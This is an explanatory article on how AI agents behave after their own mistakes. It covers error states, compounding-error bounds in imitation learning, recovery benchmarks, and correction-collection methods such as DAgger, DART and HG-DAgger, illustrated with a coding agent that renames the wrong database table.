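# Testing how AI agents behave in states reached only through their own mistakes

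## What is a state that an agent reaches only through its own mistakes?

An AI agent is a program in which a model, today usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking actions and reading their results. Coding agents edit files and run commands, computer-use agents click and type in ordinary applications, and some agents control robots. A task may take dozens or hundreds of steps, so an agent will sometimes make a mistake and have to continue from the resulting state. Researchers have worked on this problem for well over a decade in imitation learning, where a machine learns a skill such as driving by copying an expert. Good drivers rarely leave the road, so they rarely demonstrate how to get back onto it. Language-model agents have the same problem, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups built tests that start an agent in the state that follows a mistake.

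Suppose a company keeps its live customer records in a database table called `customers` and some stale records in `customers_2019`. It asks a coding agent to rename the stale table and update the code that refers to it. The agent spends eight steps looking around, then renames `customers` instead at step 9. The command succeeds without a warning, and for the next ten steps the agent edits queries, a backup script and some test data to match the new name. At step 20 the login test fails because the live application can no longer find its customer records.

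Real runs go wrong in much the same way. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coding agent tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent took the empty output as success and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the current directory was not inside a repository.

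### Policy, history and the states an agent visits

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$. The next action is a random draw whose odds depend on the goal $g$ and on everything recorded up to step $t$, so the same agent with the same task may rename the right table on one run and the wrong one on the next. The policy depends on both the model and its harness, the software around the model that controls what the model sees. A harness that trims old messages can give the same model a different policy.

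A trajectory is the full ordered record of the observations, reasoning and actions in a run. The history is the part of the trajectory that the agent can read when it acts. At step 20, the table agent's history contains the company's request, nineteen earlier actions and whatever the computer printed in response. For a language-model agent, it makes sense to count the environment and the history together as the state, because the next action depends on both. Work on robot control often uses "state" more narrowly, for the condition of the world alone.

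A policy visits some states often and others almost never. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at time $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action, and $d_\pi$ for the average of these distributions over all $T$ steps of a task. If the table agent attempts its task a thousand times and renames the wrong table at step 9 in thirty of them, then $d_\pi^{10}$ assigns 3% probability to states with a missing `customers` table. A careful engineer's distribution would assign those states almost none. The total expected cost of a run is $J(\pi) = T\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[C_\pi(s)]$, where $C_\pi(s)$ is the policy's expected cost in state $s$. The policy therefore affects the total through both what it does in each state and which states it reaches.

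The terms on-policy and off-policy are based on the same idea. Data are on-policy if the tested agent's own actions produced them, and off-policy if they came from a person or another model. Off-policy data may include states that the tested agent would seldom or never enter.

### Error states

An error state is a state that the agent's policy can reach but no sequence of acceptable actions can. In the notation above, $d_\pi^t(s) > 0$ for some $t$, and every path from the start of the task to $s$ contains at least one unacceptable action by the agent. Such an action is a policy-induced error. The first condition excludes disasters this agent would never cause. The second excludes bad situations that acceptable actions can also lead to. For example, an engineer who renames the correct table will also see tests fail for a few minutes, until the queries are updated, so a failing test alone does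 not indicate an error state.

A mistake can remain in the environment, in the history, or in both. If at step 21 the table agent works out what happened, restores the table's old name and reverses its edits, the database and the code may match what they were at step 8. But the history still contains a plan that treats `customers` as the stale table, ten steps of work based on that plan, and printed results that were true at the time and are false now. The policy conditions on all of this history. By the definition, the agent is still in an error state, though a much milder one, because no competent run would have produced that history.

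Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) provides some evidence that a record of earlier failed actions lowers an agent's performance beyond the effect of the damaged environment. It describes a test in which models took over command-line tasks that a weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, had failed. The damaged environment alone lowered their scores. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and the full action history gave the worst results. Because these were another model's errors, the experiment does not establish how an agent responds to a record of its own errors.

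Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also treats the two parts separately, letting a user rewind the code, the conversation or both. Rewinding only the code leaves the wrong reasoning in the conversation, while rewinding only the conversation leaves the agent with a renamed table and no record of who renamed it. The rewind function covers only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools. It does not undo changes that shell commands made to files, and it would not undo a database rename sent through the shell.

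It can be hard to tell whether even the environment is back to normal. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a screenshot does not show all of a computer's state. For example, a configuration file can stay altered while the screen looks right. The paper therefore counts a state as restored only if the visible screen matches and replaying the actions that originally followed the target state produces the same outcome. In the database case, a scheduled job might have run at step 15 and recorded that the company had no customers, and restoring the table's name would not correct that record.

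### What counts as acceptable

A state can be unfamiliar without being an error state. The table agent might create a new table, copy the stale rows into it, and delete the old one after checking the copy. If no engineer in its training data did it that way, the agent is in an unfamiliar state even though nothing is wrong. Covariate shift, the statistical term for the difference between the states a model trained on and the states it encounters in use, includes both valid detours like this one and error states.

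Separating detours from mistakes requires a rule for which actions were acceptable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful one. A step is an error if it is a decision that changes something rather than just observing the environment, if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and if it takes the task off every path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the last condition would make every error fatal, but the paper allows for runs in which a later step offsets an error and the task succeeds. The condition must therefore mean that the task is off course until something puts it back.

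Under the condition about evidence, whether the rename at step 9 was a mistake depends on the information available to the agent. If step 4 had printed a list showing that the application used `customers` that morning, the rename was a mistake. If the company's own documentation had labelled that table as the stale one, and nothing contradicted it, the same command was acceptable, and the resulting state would not be an error state even though the damage was the same.

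People applying the rule agree fairly well. Rahman and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and report 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which mistaken step came first. Language models doing the same job agree much less. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave 57 coding trajectories, ten of them successful, to several frontier models. The most similar pair of distinct models, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer on 21 of the 57. Two GPT-6 models each found a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. A successful run can contain a real mistake, but a human annotator flagged at most one of the ten, and so did Claude Opus 5.5 when it read them from plain pages as a human would, so the threshold for "wrong" evidently depends on who is judging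 and how.

Shen and colleagues propose a way to measure mistakes without reading the text. They rebuild the agent's situation after each step, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. This gives the value of a history, $V(h_t)$, which is the probability of success if the agent resumes from $h_t$ with its remaining budget of steps. The drop $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$ is how much step $t$ reduced that probability. If the table agent would finish eight times in ten from the end of step 8 and three times in ten from the end of step 9, the rename reduced its probability of success by 0.5. Shen and colleagues tested 95 steps that the judges had labelled as first mistakes, and 64 of them showed no drop.

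That result casts doubt on the judges' labels, but it does not prove all 64 wrong, because the two methods measure different things. A clearly mistaken step does no harm if the agent reliably notices and reverses it, and a reasonable guess based on misleading evidence can ruin a run. The value is also specific to one agent and one budget, so the same step may do little harm to a strong agent's run but ruin a weak agent's. The value measures the harm a step does very well, but deciding whether the step was acceptable still requires judging it against the information the agent had at the time.

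### Situations that tests often use instead

Many robustness tests use environmental faults, which are problems in the agent's surroundings that it did not cause, such as a missing file, a failed web request or a function that stops working halfway through a task. The agent has to find another way to do the task, but it has no reason to doubt its own earlier steps. In an error state, it should doubt the earlier steps that its current plan depends on.

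A fault can lead an agent to make a mistake. In another run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the computer reported that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent concluded without justification that it lacked permission to create the directory it needed, and ended up building it somewhere else. The missing program was a fault, but the conclusion was the agent's own mistake, and so was the trouble that followed from it. Faults alone seem to explain only a small part of failures. In 1,184 failed command-line runs, mostly with models from 2025, Zhao and colleagues attributed 8.8% of the decisive errors to an external obstacle and 57.9% to the agent's misuse of information it already had or could have checked.

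An adversarial attack is also different, because an attacker chooses the states the agent meets in order to mislead it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A good result shows that the agent can resist that attacker, but not how it behaves after an unforced mistake of its own. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes policy-induced errors from disturbances, attacks and artificially inserted mistakes.

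The closest substitute is a state produced by another agent's mistakes, as in Letta's test. The environment really is damaged, and the history contains real wrong steps. But the data are off-policy, meaning that they come from a different agent than the one being tested. The tested agent might never have renamed that table, or might have gone wrong in a subtler way that the weaker model never got far enough to try. Such a test still measures a useful skill, since agents do inherit each other's work. Whether it predicts how an agent handles its own mistakes is an empirical question.

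### Mistakes, failures and two kinds of recovery

A mistake is a wrong step, and a failure is a task that the agent did not complete. Neither guarantees the other. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of the successful runs they studied, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots controlled by AI agents, separately counts success without any error, repair of an error within the first attempt, and success on a later attempt.

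"Recovery" is also ambiguous. Local recovery means that the agent removes one error, or the obstruction it created, whether or not it completes the task. Task recovery means that the agent completes the task despite the earlier mistake. Duan and colleagues give an example of local recovery. An agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed at the next step, and three steps later had the airline's page open again. It had recovered from that error but still had to search for the flight. For the table agent, restoring the name of `customers` would be local recovery. Task recovery would also require it to rename the stale table and get the code working.

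Duan and colleagues count either a rollback or a valid alternative path as local recovery, whereas Bang and colleagues use "recovery" only for a return to an earlier intact state. An agent that left the wrong name in place and gave the application a working alias for the table would meet only the first definition.

The two kinds of recovery are loosely correlated. Among 727 runs with at least one error, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they had repaired every error, 18.0% where they had repaired only some, and 20.6% where they had repaired none. Part of the gap may exist because easier tasks have errors that are easier to fix and are also easier to finish. Neither measure can replace the other, since agents sometimes failed the task after repairing every error and sometimes completed it without repairing any.

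An agent can perform well on average and still behave badly in error states, because an average weights each state by how often the policy visits it. An agent that errs in one run in fifty could mishandle every such run and lose at most two percentage points of its success rate. Similarly, Osborne (2004) notes in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* that a player's full strategy in a game specifies what she will do even after her own mistake, although those instructions do not affect the outcome when everyone plays as intended.

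## How fast do mistakes compound when an agent has learned by imitation?

Training by imitation has a weighting problem of its own: it weights each state by how often the expert visits it. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which collects an expert's runs and trains a model to predict the expert's action at each step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, gives the training loss as

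$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h,g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is the history, $g$ is the goal and $a$ is the expert's action. The loss is low when the model gives the expert's actions high probability. Language models are first trained in much the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats learning to predict the next word as a special case of behaviour cloning in which the words are the actions.

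Covariate shift arises because the model trains on the expert's distribution of states, $d_{\pi^*}$, but acts in the distribution that its own actions produce, $d_\pi$. A model can imitate a careful engineer's demonstrations nearly perfectly and still behave unpredictably once the live `customers` table is gone, because the demonstrations contain almost no examples of what to do in that state.

### The quadratic bound

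Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the trained policy picks a different one with probability $\varepsilon$ on a step drawn from the expert's runs. A task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

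Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, where its average error rate is $\varepsilon$. The chance that it has left the expert's course by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates so far, which cannot exceed $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake has a cost of 1. The expected extra cost is then at most $T\varepsilon$ per step, or $T^2\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps. The total cost of a run cannot exceed $T$, so this bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/T$.

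The bound is somewhat loose if the error rate is the same at every step. The chance of having gone wrong by step $t$ is then about $t\varepsilon$, which is small early in the run, so the total is roughly half of $T^2\varepsilon$. But Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem, due to Kääriäinen, in which the number of mistakes does grow with $T^2$ when a learner with a small error rate on correct inputs has to predict from its own earlier outputs.

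### The same error rate with and without recovery

Take an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a task of 100 steps. Count a step as wrong if it is a mistake or if the agent is still off course after taking it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth through an agent that is completely lost after its first error. For such an agent the expected number of wrong steps is

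$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9$$

against a bound of 10. About 90% of runs contain no mistake at all. The rest lose about half the task on average.

If each step after a mistake has a probability of 0.5 of putting the task back on course, a mistake produces two wrong steps on average, including the mistake itself. With about 0.1 mistakes per run, the expected number of wrong steps per run is about 0.2. The table also includes an agent that recovers slowly, with probability 0.05 per step, and two longer tasks.

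| Steps in task | Bound | No repair | Repair probability 0.05 | Repair probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 19 | 2.0 |

Making the task ten times longer multiplies the cost by 75 for the agent that never repairs its mistakes, and by about 10 for the agent that repairs them quickly. The agents differ only in what they do after a mistake. All three have the same error rate on the expert's states, so a test that used only those states could not tell them apart. In a long task the cost is close to $\varepsilon T/r$, where $r$ is the probability of repair per step, so doubling $r$ reduces the cost as much as halving the error rate $\varepsilon$.

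The model keeps $r$ constant, which is an important oversimplification. In the database example, every query the agent edits to match the wrong name is one more to fix, so repair probably gets harder with each step the mistake goes unnoticed.

### Can a better learner avoid the square?

Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to any policy with a given error rate. It left open whether a cleverer way of learning might escape the quadratic growth, and their own worst case does not settle the matter, since behaviour cloning solves that problem perfectly after a single demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues settled it for problems with a finite list of states $\mathcal{S}$ and $N$ runs' worth of expert data. For every learning method there is some problem on which the learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times

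$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no other method improves on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the task doubles in length, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same.

The proof uses an environment in which a learner that makes a mistake gets no reward for the rest of the run. At each step, the learner has a chance of about $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ of reaching a state that the data do not cover and guessing wrong. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore about $|\mathcal{S}|t/N$, and adding this up over all steps gives an expected loss that grows with the square of the run's length. The result holds even if the learner can act in the environment for $N$ episodes and ask the expert what to do in every state it visits, because $N$ episodes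 still leave some states unvisited.

Knowing how the world responds to actions helps, because the learner can then plan a way back from a mistake. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driver who has left the road and must work out how to get back. They prove that with known dynamics and a deterministic expert, the shortfall grows as $T^{3/2}$, and that no method can do better in general when there are at least three states. A coding agent probably knows only some of the dynamics. It knows from training that a second rename can reverse the first, but not what the company's scheduled jobs have done in the meantime.

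The other escape is to assume that mistakes are repairable. Ross and colleagues define a number $u$, the most that any single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They then show that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_\pi$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the policy's error rate on its own states. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If one action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the square returns.

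The recoverability number $u$ describes what the expert could repair, but an agent trained only on clean demonstrations may be unable to do the same. In the worked example, an expert would repair any mistake at the next step, so $u = 1$ for all three agents, and each has an error rate of 0.1% on the expert's states. On their own states over 100 steps, the rates are about 0.2% for the fast repairer and 4.9% for the agent that never repairs, which gives 0.2 and 4.9 wrong steps, as before. A small $u$ therefore helps only if the agent also performs well in the states it reaches. DAgger collects expert labels in those states, and its bound grows linearly with $T$ when $u$ is a constant.

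The condition can also be false. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that it requires every suboptimal action to do little damage, which is often unrealistic where the stakes are high. For example, renaming a table meets the condition if someone notices quickly, but deleting it without a backup does not.

### How log loss can remove the horizon

In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues proved something that seems to contradict all this. Behaviour cloning can learn from a number of demonstrations that does not depend on the length of the task, provided that it minimises the log loss given at the start of this section. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the argument. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The environment's part is the same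 for every policy. So the policy with the lowest total log loss is also the one that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. Standard statistics then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\left(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\right) \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the learner's runs and the expert's, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. On the right, $\Pi$ is the set of policies available to the learner and $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs. For a deterministic expert, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most about $R$ times this squared distance, where $R$ is the largest total reward possible in one run. If a run can only succeed or fail, $R = 1$ and the length of the task does not appear in the bound. For an expert that acts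 partly at random, the general bound uses the square root of the right-hand side, so it shrinks more slowly with more data.

The result is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's because they fix the error rate per step as the task grows, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of runs, and a longer run contains more steps to learn from. The chance of leaving the expert's course at some point in a run therefore stays roughly constant, and the error rate per step falls as $1/T$. If the agent that never repairs anything has an error rate of 0.0001 on the 1,000-step task, it loses about 48 steps, or 4.8% of the task, which is almost the same share as on the 100-step task.

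The horizon-free result is consistent with the lower bound because the two rest on different assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to follow a different rule at every time step, so nothing learned about step 5 helps at step 50, and $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$. Their rewards can also add up to $T$, and these two factors together produce the $T^2$ in the bound. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists limited total cost and a policy class that shares parameters across time steps as the conditions for the horizon-free result. Language models meet the second condition because they use the same weights to choose every action. But *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) shows that training on longer histories exposes the learner to more kinds of decision and raises the effective complexity of the policy class, so the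 complexity term may still grow in practice.

Two further assumptions seem more fragile. One is that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, which can fail when, for example, a small model imitates a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in such cases, even if the best policy in $\Pi$ is at a squared distance of only 0.001 from the expert, minimizing log loss can select one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to $T$. They prove that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness in the worst case. A method that compares whole sequences avoids it in principle but is computationally impractical.

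The other assumption is that the demonstrations contain no noise. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$ at each step, while the learner has to match the noise-free expert. Learning only from recorded runs of $T$ steps then requires roughly $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ times as much data. For 100 steps, that is about 3 times as much with 1% noise and about 190 times with 5%. If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert about states from its own runs, the data requirement grows only polynomially with $T$. This may help explain why asking the expert during training often works better in practice, although it was unnecessary according to the older theory.

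Even when all its assumptions hold, the log-loss guarantee works by making departures from the expert's course rare. It doesn't limit what the agent does after a departure, so an agent could satisfy the guarantee and still mishandle every error state it reaches.

### Robots and continuous actions

The results so far assume that a learner can match the expert exactly on most steps. That is reasonable for a coding agent, which can reproduce a command character for character. But a robot cannot reproduce a steering angle or a joint torque exactly, so if any deviation counts as a mistake, it makes one at every step.

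Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can grow far faster than quadratically. They consider systems in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when left alone and under the expert's control. Even in these systems, if a smooth, deterministic policy depends only on the current state, its error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. A growth factor of 1.05 per step would multiply an error by about 130 over 100 steps.

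In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which one it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the systems, and small errors there compound. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. If the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from the expert's recorded runs can avoid exponential error growth.

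Robots trained by imitation nevertheless work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to two common practices. In action chunking, the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before it looks at the state again. This breaks the loop in which it reacts to its own errors, and provably prevents those errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. If only the expert keeps the system stable, adding random noise to the expert's actions during data collection can prevent exponential growth, because the recordings then show the expert correcting small deviations. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

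Many recent robot models avoid continuous outputs by dividing each movement into a finite set of bins and predicting the bin as a language model predicts a word. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the error this rounding adds grows only polynomially with the horizon under log loss, if the dynamics are already stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense.

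### Success after many steps as a power of $p$

A simpler argument about compounding is popular in discussions of language models. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$, which falls towards zero however good the agent is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the argument round and calculate the length of task that an agent can complete with success rate $s$:

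$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

At a 50% success rate, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has a horizon of 693. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula from Sinha and colleagues assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects itself. They say both assumptions are for illustration only. The "no repair" column of the table describes the same agent, but measures how many steps it loses instead of whether it finishes without a mistake.

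Accuracy often changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, looking up and adding one number each turn. The largest model in their main comparison, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its sums were still free of mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and part of the decline came from their own earlier errors in the history. When accuracy falls during a run, a formula based on the first few steps overestimates the horizon.

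The error can also go the other way. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applied the same idea to task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. It assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next moment. Toby Ord has since withdrawn that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

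The hazard can decline even if agents do not improve as they work. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, which would predict 37% success at 100 steps. The actual success rate is 57%, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs that have not yet failed.

Self-correction changes the calculation more. With an error rate of 0.001, $p^t$ gives 37% success after 1,000 steps. If the agent repairs mistakes with probability 0.5 per step, it is on course at the end of 99.8% of such runs. $p^t$ is the chance of a run with no mistakes, and it usually understates the chance of a successful run because real agents often correct themselves, as Zhao and colleagues found.

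Some mistakes are permanent, however. If one mistake in ten is permanent and the agent quickly fixes the rest, success after 1,000 steps is about 90%, and the 50% horizon is about 6,900 steps instead of 693. The formula still works if $1-p$ is the rate of mistakes the agent never repairs, but that rate can't be determined from accuracy on the expert's states.

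## What does training on the agent's own mistakes achieve?

An agent can learn to repair its mistakes if its training data include the states that mistakes lead to, with a good action for each. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles. The correct output for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so pictures from near the edge were paired with the steering needed to get back. After training, the network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that a network trained by watching a human driver would also need examples of returning to the road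 centre after a mistake.

A later version did learn from a human driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau supplied the missing states by computing 14 more images from each camera image. These showed the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side and up to 6 degrees off course. For each, he adjusted the steering to lead back to the point the driver was heading for. After learning from five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

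This method works for the van because simple formulas can calculate both the view from a displaced position and the correct steering. The state of a code repository after an agent has spent ten steps acting on a wrong belief can't be calculated this way. To get that state into the training data, the agent has to make the mistake, and someone has to supply the right response.

### Dataset Aggregation

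DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, does this in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy $\hat\pi$ learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. In round $i$, a mixture of expert and learner carries out the task. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner chooses it otherwise, which gives the policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. The probability $\beta_i$ shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
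3. The expert labels every state that the run visited with the action it would have taken there, whichever of the two was in control.
4. The new pairs of state and label join all the earlier ones.
5. A new policy learns from the whole collection, and the next round begins. At the end, the policy that does best in validation is kept.

For the agent that renamed the live `customers` table, an engineer would read the run and label each step with the right action. The label for step 9 would be renaming the stale table, and the label for step 10 would be the command that restores the live table's original name, `customers`. No recording of the engineer's own work would contain the second label.

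The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy in each round and then finds out that round's loss. Its regret is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. If the loss function is strongly convex, retraining on everything collected so far drives the average regret to zero. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the learner's disagreement with the expert on the states from that round. Once the expert has stopped taking turns, those are the learner's own states. A low average loss therefore means that the successive policies did well on their own states on average, and at least one of them must have done as well as the average. For that policy,

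$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

after $N$ rounds, where $N$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The constant $u$ is again the recoverability number, so DAgger replaces the quadratic growth with linear growth only where an expert could repair the mistakes.

The other quantity, $\epsilon_N$, is the loss of the best available policy on all the states collected, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small. A model may be too weak to imitate the expert both on the road and in the ditch. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. Large neural networks also do not satisfy the convexity condition.

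In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. Ross and colleagues used 20 in each of their experiments. One used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. Each round added about one lap of steering labels from a human. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none contained a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

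In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. Policies trained by plain imitation often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the training data had no examples of standing right next to one. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but then learned from the expert's labels how to get free. The best DAgger policy travelled 3,030 units on average through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Its training let the expert act half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Leaving the learner in sole control from the second round on gave an average of 2,980 units, possibly because much of its early data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

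The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner's mistakes can affect only one input, its guess at the previous letter. A model that was always given the correct previous letter during training read 83.6% of characters correctly, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%.

### Cheaper and safer ways to collect corrections

DAgger is awkward to use with people and physical machines. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) points out that labelling the robot's bad runs is tedious, that a half-trained robot may do something dangerous, and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. DART instead leaves the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's commands, so that the recordings include corrections. It trains a provisional policy on the first demonstrations, measures how that policy's commands differ from the expert's, and sets the size and direction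 of the noise to match.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger. On the hardest, a humanoid body, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during data collection, whereas the policies DAgger had to run scored 80% below the expert. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. After 40 demonstrations per person, the robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with behaviour cloning. When the noise was doubled, the success rate with DART was 72%, perhaps because the extra noise made the demonstrations harder for people to perform.

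Adding random noise to the expert's actions produces small errors close to the expert's path. This suits a robot arm, which mostly makes errors like these. It would do little to teach a coding agent to recover from a false belief about which database table is live, because randomly disturbing an engineer's typing does not create that belief.

In the original DAgger method, a person either labels actions that never take effect or shares control of the car with a network that takes over at random moments. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both degrade the labels, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. In their version, the network drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control, and only the human's actions during the takeover become training data.

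They tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. The obstacles were simulated, but part of the experiment used a real car. Over about a kilometre of driving with the real car, the policy trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues say this is too little driving to support strong statistical conclusions. The simulated runs favoured HG-DAgger more clearly, because DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human had control less often.

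Kelly and colleagues also deliberately started a trained policy in bad situations. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several copies of the network, and set a threshold based on the levels of uncertainty at which the human had intervened. When the policy started from positions above the threshold, its collision rate was 12 times higher than from positions below it, and it left the road 20 times as often. A test that started only from ordinary positions would have missed most of these failures.

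Human takeover depends on someone noticing the danger in time. A person could plausibly notice a car drifting towards the edge, but the wrong rename at step 9 succeeded without a warning, so an engineer watching the screen might well have let the agent continue until the login test failed.

AggreVaTe addresses another weakness of DAgger, which treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Choosing a clumsy search command and dropping a database table both count as one error. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), the learner runs up to some step and tries an action there, and the expert then completes the task. The total penalty from that point on becomes the label for the action, so the learner is trained to avoid actions according to how much harm they would do even with an expert to clean up. The method needs a lot of work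 from the expert. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), each run tries an action at one randomly chosen step, so a whole expert completion yields a single example.

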